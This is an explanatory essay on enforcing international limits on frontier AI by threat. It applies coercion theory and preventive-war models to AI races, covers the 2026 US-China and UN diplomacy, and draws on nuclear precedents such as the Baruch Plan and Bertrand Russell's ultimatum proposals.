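# Enforcing limits on AI development by threat: force, accumulated power and the risk of escalation

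## What it means to enforce limits on AI by threat

Enforcing limits on AI by threat means getting other states to stop some kind of AI development, or never to begin it, by giving them reason to expect harm if they go ahead. The threatened harm ranges from trade sanctions to air strikes. The limits apply to the most capable systems. Some proposals would cap the compute anyone may use to train a model, meaning the processing power, counted in operations or in numbers of AI chips. Others would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

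A government can restrain its own companies by law, but not those of other countries. If either the United States or China stopped training larger models and the other carried on, the dangerous system would still arrive, perhaps somewhat later, and the state that had stopped would face it from a weaker position. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard loss of human control as the default outcome of superintelligence built in the near term. On that view it hardly matters who builds it, and a single holdout can undo everybody else's restraint. People who worry more about a rival's dominance than about loss of control also conclude that one holdout is too many, because they see the holdout itself as the danger.

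So enforcing a limit requires some way of dealing with states that refuse it. What works depends partly on why a state refuses. A government may think the danger is exaggerated, or it may accept the danger but trust its own engineers to avoid it. In both cases, a threat could at least change what the government expects to gain or lose by refusing. If a government would welcome the limit but suspects others of cheating, inspections would be more useful than threats.

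### Three responses to a rival's project

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, imagines a state with highly convincing evidence, enough for a probability above 75 per cent, that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state fears for its values or interests if that happens. It can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercive action.

Acquiescence means letting the rival go ahead. This avoids a fight, but the rival alone then decides what safety precautions to take and how to use the system. Belfield expects smaller countries to acquiesce but doubts that great powers would, though he lists cases in which great powers accepted something comparable. Britain gave up its leading position to the United States without a war between them, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while the Soviets were acquiring atomic and then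 thermonuclear bombs.

Belfield sketches an agreement with two main clauses. Nobody would deploy the system until its builders could prove that it was aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intend, and the parties would settle beforehand which uses to allow. Such a deal faces a commitment problem because it would suit both sides, but one of them would later gain by breaking it. Belfield considers possible remedies, including inspectors and sensors in data centres, advance notice of large training runs, and hardware locks that would need both states' consent before a run could start. He leaves open whether they would be enough.

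Threats are attractive because a state can make them alone, but Belfield argues that when they fail, they can lead to a war neither side intended. In his account, sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined state rather than stop it. The government that tried them must then give up or do something harsher. Its rival cannot tell where the harsher measures will end, so it has every reason to prepare for the worst. He concludes that an agreement before deployment may be the least bad option.

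Agreement and threat are harder to separate than this suggests. A state that is about to win might sign an agreement because it expects the others to combine against it if it refuses, in which case the threat is already part of the negotiation. Belfield concedes part of this. He allows that extremely careful threats might bring a state back to the table, and he says, with some hedging, that Cold War deterrence and arms control supported each other.

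His scenario also assumes, for clarity, that one powerful system arrives suddenly and that each state knows how far its rival has got. He doubts these assumptions and finds gradual progress more plausible. Gradual progress makes threats harder to use, because there is no obvious time to issue the ultimatum.

### The vocabulary of threats

Coercion is changing another state's behaviour by threatening to harm it or to defeat its plans. It works through harm still to come, as when a shopkeeper pays protection money to avoid having his shop burned down. If the coercer has to carry out the threat, coercion has at least partly failed. Bombing a laboratory is not coercion in itself, because it destroys the laboratory whether or not anyone changes their mind, but the expectation of a second raid may be coercive.

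Deterrence is a threat meant to stop a state from starting something, such as each superpower's Cold War threat to answer a nuclear attack in kind. Compellence is a threat meant to make a state stop or undo what it is already doing, as when the Obama administration and its allies used sanctions to press Iran into curbing its nuclear programme. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence could require either. The enforcer only has to deter a state that has not begun a forbidden training run, but it has to compel one that has. To comply, that state's government must back down in front of its own public.

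Both kinds of threat need to be credible, which means the target believes the other side would carry them out. For example, children learn early not to believe a parent who threatens to cancel a holiday the whole family is looking forward to.

Threats also need assurance, the implied promise that the coercer will leave a state alone if it complies. A robber who seems likely to shoot anyway gives his victim no reason to hand over the wallet. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions, but the first Trump administration then left the deal and reimposed sanctions. Governments weighing a similar bargain over AI may therefore doubt that the other side will keep its promise.

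A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, when no attack by that rival is imminent. Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria is an example. Military enforcement of an AI limit would nearly always be preventive, because the point would be to strike before the forbidden system existed.

### The enforcement ladder

An enforcer's options form an enforcement ladder that runs from diplomatic pressure through sanctions and sabotage to military force.

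| Step | What it could mean against an AI project | Parallel from nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic pressure | Protests, public accusations, demands for inspection, offers of a deal | The negotiations that led to the Iran deal |
| Sanctions | Shutting firms out of international payments, refusing them chips, cutting off rented cloud computing | The sanctions on Iran before that deal |
| Clandestine operations | Stealing the model, corrupting its training data, disabling servers or their power supply | Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges |
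| Military force | Strikes on data centres and the plants that supply them | Israel's strike in Syria |

The US policy of withholding its best AI chips from China resembles the second step but does not quite belong to it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time also for overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the American lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. He did not present the curbs as a penalty that China could escape by accepting a limit on its AI. The curbs may well slow China, but they do not coerce it, because they come with no demand.

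The chip curbs show how sanctions lose their effect over time. Bessent sees few Chinese orders even for the H200, as China tries to build its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind. Donald Trump is less comfortable, and said of the Chinese that if America will not sell them chips, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Belfield argues that sanctions are generally less effective against richer and more powerful states, which are also the states most likely to be near the frontier of AI.

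Carrying out an operation in secret lowers the risk of retaliation, but a government that does not know who broke its servers, or why, does not know what it would have to stop doing to avoid further attacks. An enforcer who wants to change that government's behaviour has to let it guess who was responsible, and so loses much of the protection against retaliation.

An enforcer may also not have time to climb the ladder one step at a time. That depends on the breakout time, the interval between a state's decision to break a limit and its reaching the forbidden capability. Sanctions can take years to hurt. If breakout took a few months, an enforcer who began at the bottom of the ladder would still be at the sanctions stage when the system was finished. It would have to start with sabotage or bombing, or threaten them clearly long before anyone broke the limit.

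### Who would enforce

Proposals differ over who may escalate and on whose authority. MIRI has drafted a treaty whose members could respond to a forbidden AI project with sabotage, seizure or military action. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires no treaty. Rival states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. In a third plan, one state, in most versions the United States, would first gain a decisive strategic advantage and then impose limits. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

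Barnett and Scher compare plans similar to these. They rate the risk of war as low under an internationally coordinated halt, and as high under both mutual threats of sabotage and an American national project. For an approach that leaves AI development mostly to companies, they rate the risk of war as medium and the risk of losing control of AI as among the highest. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who openly favour the halt, and the low rating for war assumes that the world has agreed to it. If a great power refused to join, the enforcers would again have to rely on sanctions, sabotage and strikes, with the dangers that Belfield describes.

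### Limits in force at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no binding international limit on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The closest thing to a binding treaty on any kind of AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, explains why the convention was still not in force in September 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, and only the EU had deposited one. Even in force, it would be a poor tool for stopping anyone, because it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the conference of its parties could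 interpret and monitor but not punish.

In the United States, the main instrument is a voluntary accord between the White House and the large developers. At a meeting on 3 December, described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These promises cover how a company oversees its models but do not limit how powerful those models can be. National laws have more force because courts enforce them, but they bind only developers the state can reach, which excludes a rival government's own project.

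The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next round due in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. They would use the channel to send warnings, for instance that an autonomous agent had broken into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, as the consultant Paul Triolo pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship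 would allow.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that agreement does not appear in any of the written statements from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor it. On November 20, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details or date. In Shenzhen he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. By early December, no reports had surfaced of a separate round of talks between officials.

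The United Nations is at an even earlier stage. At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing declaration is a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. One proposal at the summit would amount to a mild sanction. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government have signed, as reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

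A year is an ambitious deadline, judging by the UN's record. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013. Shortly before the Barbados summit, governments extended those talks to 2028. Guterres also warned in Barbados that two countries and a small number of companies can turn AI into a weapon. The two countries are presumably the United States and China. If so, anyone trying to enforce a limit on frontier AI would have to change the position of at least one nuclear-armed power that has accepted no such limit.

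## When a threat makes a state stop

Modern coercion theory goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), an introduction for soldiers and officials, takes Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) as the starting point. Schelling saw threats and violence as part of bargaining, and the bargain can be written as two conditions. The coercer must be better off carrying out the threat than letting the matter drop, and the target must be better off giving in than holding out.

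### Whether the coercer would do it

Suppose a government threatens to bomb a rival's data centres unless the rival stops training a forbidden model, and the rival carries on. The government will go through with the attack only if

p·B > K

Here p is the chance that the attack works, B is what stopping the project is worth to the attacker, and K is what the attacker expects to lose by attacking, including through retaliation. If p is 0.5 and B is 10, attacking is worthwhile as long as K is below 5. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured such values for a real AI project.

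This condition does not include the harm to the target. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* disprove the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the coercer. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example of people who walk against the lights on a busy street. A collision would hurt them far more than the driver, but a driver who believes they will keep walking has to brake.

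B depends heavily on what a government believes about AI. A government that expects superintelligence to escape human control would accept heavy losses to stop it, while one that wants to protect its lead would accept only much smaller ones. A rival that thinks the danger is exaggerated may suspect that the enforcer privately thinks so too. p is also doubtful, because an attack that sets a project back by a few months gains only part of B.

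The enforcer knows its own B and K better than the target does, and it has an incentive to exaggerate its determination. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), shows how this incentive weakened Russia's warnings in July 1914. Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings persuaded few people in Berlin.

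Proof would be more persuasive than words, but giving it can weaken the threat. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well the Japanese army could fight. Explaining its war plans to the Russians might have won Japan concessions, but could also have ruined the plans. An enforcer with hidden access to a rival's servers would have the same problem, because the rival would cut off that access as soon as it saw the evidence.

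### Whether the target would comply

The target stops only if

W − rD ≥ V − qC

W is the value to the target of complying, and V is the value of continuing. If the target continues, the coercer carries out the threat with probability q, and the target loses C. If the target complies, it faces a further demand with probability r and would lose D as a result.

Suppose the target values continuing at V = 10 and complying at W = 6, and sees a probability q = 0.5 of a punishment that would lower its payoff by C = 12. If it expects no further demands, continuing is worth 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 and complying is worth 6, so it stops. Now suppose it also sees a probability r = 0.5 of a second demand after it complies, which would lower its payoff by 6. Complying is then worth 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3, less than the 4 from continuing, so the target refuses even though the threat is as credible and severe as before.

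The coercer could still get a deal by lowering r to a third, adding a payment worth 1, or raising q to about 0.58. But a government that works hard to look ready to attack may also make a second demand seem more likely.

Assurance therefore matters as much as the threat. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, argues that the suffering has to appear "contingent on [the victim's] behavior". If the target in the example expected the same even chance of attack after complying, giving in would be worth 0 and refusing would be worth 4, even if it expected no second demand.

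In the autumn of 1939, Stalin wanted Finland to give him a naval base, a new border and several islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad from a German attack. The Finns refused, and according to Fearon one of the main reasons was that they did not trust Stalin to stop there. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland lost more land than Stalin had first asked for.

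Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, uses the Finnish case to explain why strong states so often fail when they threaten much weaker ones. A state that gives in acquires a reputation for doing so, and it weighs this harm when deciding whether to comply. A coercer could offset the harm by demanding less or offering a side payment, but Sechser argues that strong coercers tend to underestimate it and so offer too little.

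Sechser's later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, models how the prospect of a second dispute affects the first. The coercer does not know whether its target is tough or weak, meaning whether war would harm it less or more. Suppose the disputed object is worth 1, the coercer wins a war half the time, and war does harm worth 0.1 to a tough target and 0.3 to a weak one. In a single encounter, the weak target accepts any demand up to 0.8. If it expects a second dispute that matters half as much as the first, it accepts only up to 0.7, because by refusing now it can pass for tough and face a smaller demand later.

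Greater strength also makes the coercer bolder. In the single encounter, a coercer that would lose 0.1 by fighting makes the large demand whenever it puts the chance of a tough target below 50 per cent. One that would lose only 0.02 makes it whenever it puts that chance below 62.5 per cent. An enforcer with a large military lead may therefore demand more than it needs and meet more refusals.

Sechser also collected historical cases in *Militarized Compellent Threats*. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva thought it absurd that, in these data, threats succeed more often when the coercer has no nuclear weapons and when its conventional forces are weaker. Sechser's model could explain this pattern, because in it strong states demand more and so fail more often. Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how much the coercers demanded.

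Power can also directly weaken a state's assurances. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a powerful state can easily punish defiance, but little prevents it from making further demands after the target complies, so it has to build a reputation for restraint. Their evidence is a survey of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. It supports the argument's psychology, but ordinary citizens answering a questionnaire are in a different position from a government facing an ultimatum.

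One explanation *Coercion, Survival, and War* gives for failed American coercion is that the demands were too severe for the target to concede. A government that believes advanced AI will decide whether it remains independent would put W close to zero if it had to stop while others continued. A limit that also bound the enforcer would raise W considerably.

### Why compellence is usually harder than deterrence

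Most scholars of coercion think it is harder to make a state stop something than to keep it from starting. Schelling attributes this partly to timing. A state that wants to deter another can set a limit and wait, perhaps for decades, leaving the first move to the other side. A state that wants to make another stop has to set a deadline, and if the deadline passes without compliance, it must act or look foolish.

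Assurance is also easier to give in deterrence, because a state that is told not to act knows roughly what compliance involves. A government that halts a training run, by contrast, has to wonder whether the next demand will concern its existing models, its chips or its researchers.

A threat is also less likely to work once the state has spent money on the project. Suppose a finished system is worth 10 but costs 3 to build. Before the project starts, V is 7. With the same threat and the same fear of a second demand as above, going ahead is worth 1 and complying is worth 3, so the threat deters the state. Once the state has spent the 3, V is 10 and going ahead is worth 4, while complying is still worth 3, so the threat fails.

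This is difficult to check against history because successful deterrence leaves so little evidence. A government that never starts a project may have feared the consequences or may never have wanted it. Still, the argument is a reason to announce an AI limit, and the penalty for breaking it, well before anyone comes close to the limit.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

If an attack on a rival's AI project could end in nuclear war, K will exceed p·B for nearly any project, and few people will believe that the enforcer would choose to attack. Schelling described a way round this problem, "the threat that leaves something to chance", in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The enforcer takes a step, such as putting its forces on alert, that creates some danger of a war neither side chooses, which could start through an accident or a misread radar screen.

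Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, and the enforcer values the end of the project at 10. The enforcer would never choose war. But a step that carries a 5 per cent risk of war has an expected loss of only 5, so it is worth taking if the rival is more likely than not to give in afterwards. With V = 10 and W = 6 as before, and no fear of further demands, the same risk reduces the rival's value of continuing to 5, which is less than W, so the rival should give in.

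If the state does not stop, the enforcer has to take another step or back down, and the risks accumulate. Ten steps that each carry a 5 per cent risk of war carry a combined risk of about 40 per cent. Fearon explains why governments might take such steps anyway. Any government can claim to be determined, so one that really is can prove it only by doing something a less determined government would not dare to do, and that often means running a real risk of war.

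### When no promise is good enough

Fearon also asked why rational governments fight. Since war destroys lives and wealth, some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute should always leave both sides better off than fighting. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which can lead to preventive war even when neither side misjudges the other.

Imagine two states that divide something worth 1 every year. One of them is growing stronger, so the other is in relative decline. Let δ be the weight each puts on next year compared with this year. With δ = 0.9, owning the whole thing for ever is worth 10 today. If the declining state fights now, it wins everything with probability p and pays a one-off cost of c, so war is worth

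p/(1 − δ) − c

(In these formulas, p is the chance of winning a war, rather than the chance that a single attack works.)

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most it can receive this year is the whole 1. The rising state would gladly promise it a generous share of later years as well, in order to avoid an attack. By next year, however, the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen to p′, and the rising state will concede only what its rival could still gain by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most

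1 + δ·max(0, p′/(1 − δ) − c)

The zero is there because a state can always give in and keep nothing instead of fighting a hopeless war. Example values, all with δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, show how the comparison can come out.

| Chance of winning next year (p′) | Cost of war (c) | Value of war now | Value of peace, at most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| 0.45 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
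| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

The declining state attacks if it is about to lose a lot of power quickly and war would do it fairly little harm. A small decline gives it too little reason to fight, and a very destructive war is worse than giving in. It attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and Fearon stresses that this can happen even if it doesn't expect the rising state ever to attack it.

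Fearon's historical example is again 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, partly because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because Austria could not have held a stronger Russia to it. He claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

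The model predicts war rather readily. With c = 1, the declining state attacks as soon as it expects its chance of winning to drop below about 0.43, a fall of only seven percentage points. This is partly because the rising state takes all the later gains from peace, and partly because a one-off loss is small compared with an endless stream of benefits.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general rule. War follows when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the part of the stakes that neither side could secure by fighting. In his model of preventive war, fighting destroys a fixed share of the stakes, and the declining state makes the offers and so keeps the surplus. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes and both states care a great deal about the future, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points to make war certain.

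Predicting preventive war thus depends heavily on judging how far a rival's AI would shift the balance of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state on the verge of superintelligence and concludes that the risk of war is significant. If superintelligence would leave everyone else defenceless, p′ is near zero and the conclusion is hard to avoid, unless the war would be ruinous.

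Fearon himself doubts that the shift would be so large. In a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that even very advanced AI would probably not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. The state could not test either plan realistically beforehand, and the rival could use decoys or move its weapons. If he is right, a state that lost the AI race would still be too dangerous to invade. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent might still attack.

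Conceding is also harder when the thing in dispute is a source of power, like the Finnish islands. A state that gives up advanced AI is less able to resist the next demand, which makes that demand more likely. Powell, building on other work by Fearon, finds that states can still avoid war if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, and that the danger comes from a single concession that changes it sharply. This seems to favour an AI limit that both sides tighten in stages over an ultimatum to one of them to give up everything at once, provided that AI progresses gradually enough to allow stages.

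A rising state can also reduce the danger by sharing or giving up some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which Fearon reads as a way to remove the motive for preventive war. Mueller suggests that transparency and technology-sharing agreements might serve the same purpose for AI.

### Attacking on suspicion

In Fearon's model of preventive war, power shifts by itself, as when one economy outgrows another, but a forbidden AI project starts because a government decides to start it. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study power shifts that result from such decisions, and in their account the outcome depends on whether a rival can see the decision. If it can, the threat of preventive war deters the project and peace holds. Otherwise, the state may be tempted to finish in secret, and the rival,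 knowing this, may attack on ambiguous evidence.

Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that were not arming. They illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

If fear of attack makes some states stop their secret projects, innocent states could make up a larger share of those that intelligence agencies flag. Suppose the agencies flag 80 per cent of states with a secret project and 10 per cent of states without one. If 20 states in 100 have a project, the agencies flag 16 of them and 8 innocent states. If fear of attack reduces that number to 5, they flag 4 states with a project and 9 or 10 innocent states. An innocent state then has a strong reason to let inspectors in, provided it trusts them not to pass on its other secrets.

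### The race to advanced AI as a game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, model a race between two identical countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The countries choose at the same moment between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and exactly one of them will build AGI. A country that accelerates while the other does not improves its chance of being first, but if either accelerates, both are exposed to the added danger.

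Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Accelerating alone raises its expected payoff from 6 to 8.4, before subtracting a loss that both countries share. If that loss is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. If the loss is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets only 5.4, so mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because neither country wants to be the only one that holds back. To achieve mutual restraint, each must be convinced that the other will hold back.

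Abraham and colleagues also model the countries as choosing repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier while AGI seems far off, as long as careful development also brings greater benefits in the meantime. When AGI is close, a country that cheats has less future cooperation to lose. Abraham and colleagues put great weight on verification because a country can respond only to cheating it detects.

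Neither country in this model can bomb, sabotage or sanction the other. Each can punish the other's acceleration only by accelerating too. In the example with a shared cost of 1, an expected penalty of more than 1.4 for accelerating alone would make mutual restraint stable, but the model does not cover whether anyone would impose that penalty or how the target would respond. It also assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the danger, which removes much of what makes coercion difficult in practice.

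*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, does allow attacks. Root's first model is a single round between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might produce), repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

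In Root's model, sabotage is a way to compete, and it comes with no demand that a rival could meet to make it stop. He finds conditions for cooperation only when he includes dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. In Abraham and colleagues' single-round game, restraint is also stable only when the shared danger is large enough. Both results depend on payoffs the researchers chose, so they cannot show how large the danger is or whether Washington and Beijing would agree about it.

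## Threats between great powers over the atomic bomb, 1945–1969

For four years after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It wanted to stop others from building them, and its bombs might have frightened other governments into accepting a ban, but it never threatened war to get one. In the early 1960s it considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it. In 1969, when China already had the bomb, the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack the programme.

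These threats are the closest precedents for one great power trying to deny another a technology as important as advanced AI, but the comparison is imperfect. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) look to the 1940s for lessons about AI, but point out that private companies build most AI and that AI is harder for outsiders to monitor than nuclear activity. Further nuclear development also adds little strategic value once a state can retaliate after any first strike, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI.

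### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, set out the American terms in a speech on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license the rest. Only the authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives, which would help it recognise what a cheating government was doing.

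This division would also have simplified inspection. A plant that makes fuel for power stations may also be able to make bomb material, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge its owners' intentions. If only the authority could run such plants, any other plant of this kind would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

The authority would spread its plants over several countries, and Baruch warned that a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Because that left so little time to respond, he wanted the treaty to fix the penalties in advance and to let no state block them. Under the UN Charter, any of five great powers, including the Soviet Union, could veto punishment.

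Baruch did not specify the penalties. Treaty terms proposed later that year (which appear in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*) might have given other states a right of self-defence after a grave violation, and so a legal ground for war. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the voting rules were. He had a point, since abolishing the veto might have made it easier to gather allies but would not have made a war with the Soviet Union any less destructive.

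The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Before that, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet Union would have had to allow a survey of its resources. Wallace complained that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far Soviet science had progressed or what uranium and thorium the Soviets had. Under the plan, they would have had to reveal both before the United States decided whether to proceed.

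### The Soviet counter-proposal

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would renounce atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty coming into force. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm before anyone checked what the Soviet Union was building.

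The Soviet position on inspection softened later in the year, as the historian David Holloway shows from Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. American delegates were attacking the Soviet proposals for not addressing international control, so Foreign Minister Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed in November. But these bodies would belong to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Holloway cautions that the two men may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb.

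At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from being adopted. The American government had its own reason to keep the bomb. Its army was demobilising quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history.

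Neither side's plan gave the other enough assurance. Baruch's terms required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to a rival that still had its bombs and could call off the arrangement. The United States would have had to give up its bombs in return for a promise under Gromyko's plan. Changing the order of the steps might still not have been enough to secure an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

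The plan also had no penalty for refusing to join. It would have punished only states that signed the treaty and then broke it, so the Soviet Union could reject the plan and keep working on its bomb.

### Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the countries that favoured international control of the atomic bomb to form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join. Russell had opposed the First World War, and readers have long argued about whether he was now calling for an attack.

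In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) distinguishes a call to attack the Soviets from a call to attack them only if they reject a demand. He also asks whether Russell expected them to reject it, and finds that Russell's expectation changed over time.

| Date | Occasion | What Russell proposed | Whether he expected the Soviets to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Magazine article | A confederation that the Soviet Union must join, with war if it finally refuses | Gave no odds, but was moderately hopeful elsewhere |
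| December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | An alliance that tells Russia to join or fight | Inclined to think so |
| March 1948 | Magazine article | The same kind of threat | Ventured no opinion |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille | The same kind of threat | No, though he hoped he was wrong |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | A stronger Western alliance, with no ultimatum | Hoped the Soviets would see they could not win a war |

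The letter to Marseille, an American correspondent, is the most warlike of these. In it, Russell (1948), in *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*, reports that military strategists had told him neither air power nor atomic bombs could then stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe as far as the Straits of Dover. He was sure America would win in the end, but thought that Western Europe, once invaded, would be "lost to civilization for centuries". He still considered the war worthwhile, but would have much preferred to wait until the West could defend its lines in Germany and Italy.

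It may seem odd to make a threat that one expects to fail. Russell feared a later war, fought with atomic bombs on both sides, which would be far worse. Suppose an early war would cost 30 and a later one 100. Let f be the chance that the Soviets refuse and the early war follows, and m the chance of a later war if nobody makes the threat. If either Soviet compliance or defeat would end the danger, the threat is the better choice when

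30f < 100m

In the early 1950s Russell put the chances of war at six to four. With m = 0.6, the threat is worth making even if the Soviets are certain to refuse, but with m = 0.2 it is worth making only if the chance of refusal is below two-thirds. The argument depends heavily on how likely the later war was, and on the early war being much less destructive. The later war never came, which does not prove that it was unlikely. But Russell's description of Western Europe under Soviet occupation makes it hard to argue that the early war would have done little damage.

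The American diplomat George Kennan, who proposed to contain Soviet power patiently, had another objection to threats. David Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* quotes his warning that threats could make it too damaging for the Soviet government to yield, even when yielding was the sensible choice. Kennan argued that any demand should let the government comply without losing too much prestige. Blitz considers it a weakness that Russell never engaged with this argument.

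Russell's letter also raises a problem of assurance. In public he was willing to let the Soviets keep their form of government if they accepted international control of armaments, but he told Marseille that "Communism must be wiped out". A Soviet leader who suspected that this was the real aim would have had little reason to accept international control.

When newspapers reported that Russell had called for atomic war in a speech at Westminster School, he denied having urged immediate war. In 1951 he admitted that he had once thought threats might persuade the Soviets to accept the Baruch Plan. Two years later he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published Russell's letter in 1954. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it".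 In his autobiography he blamed his earlier denials on a faulty memory.

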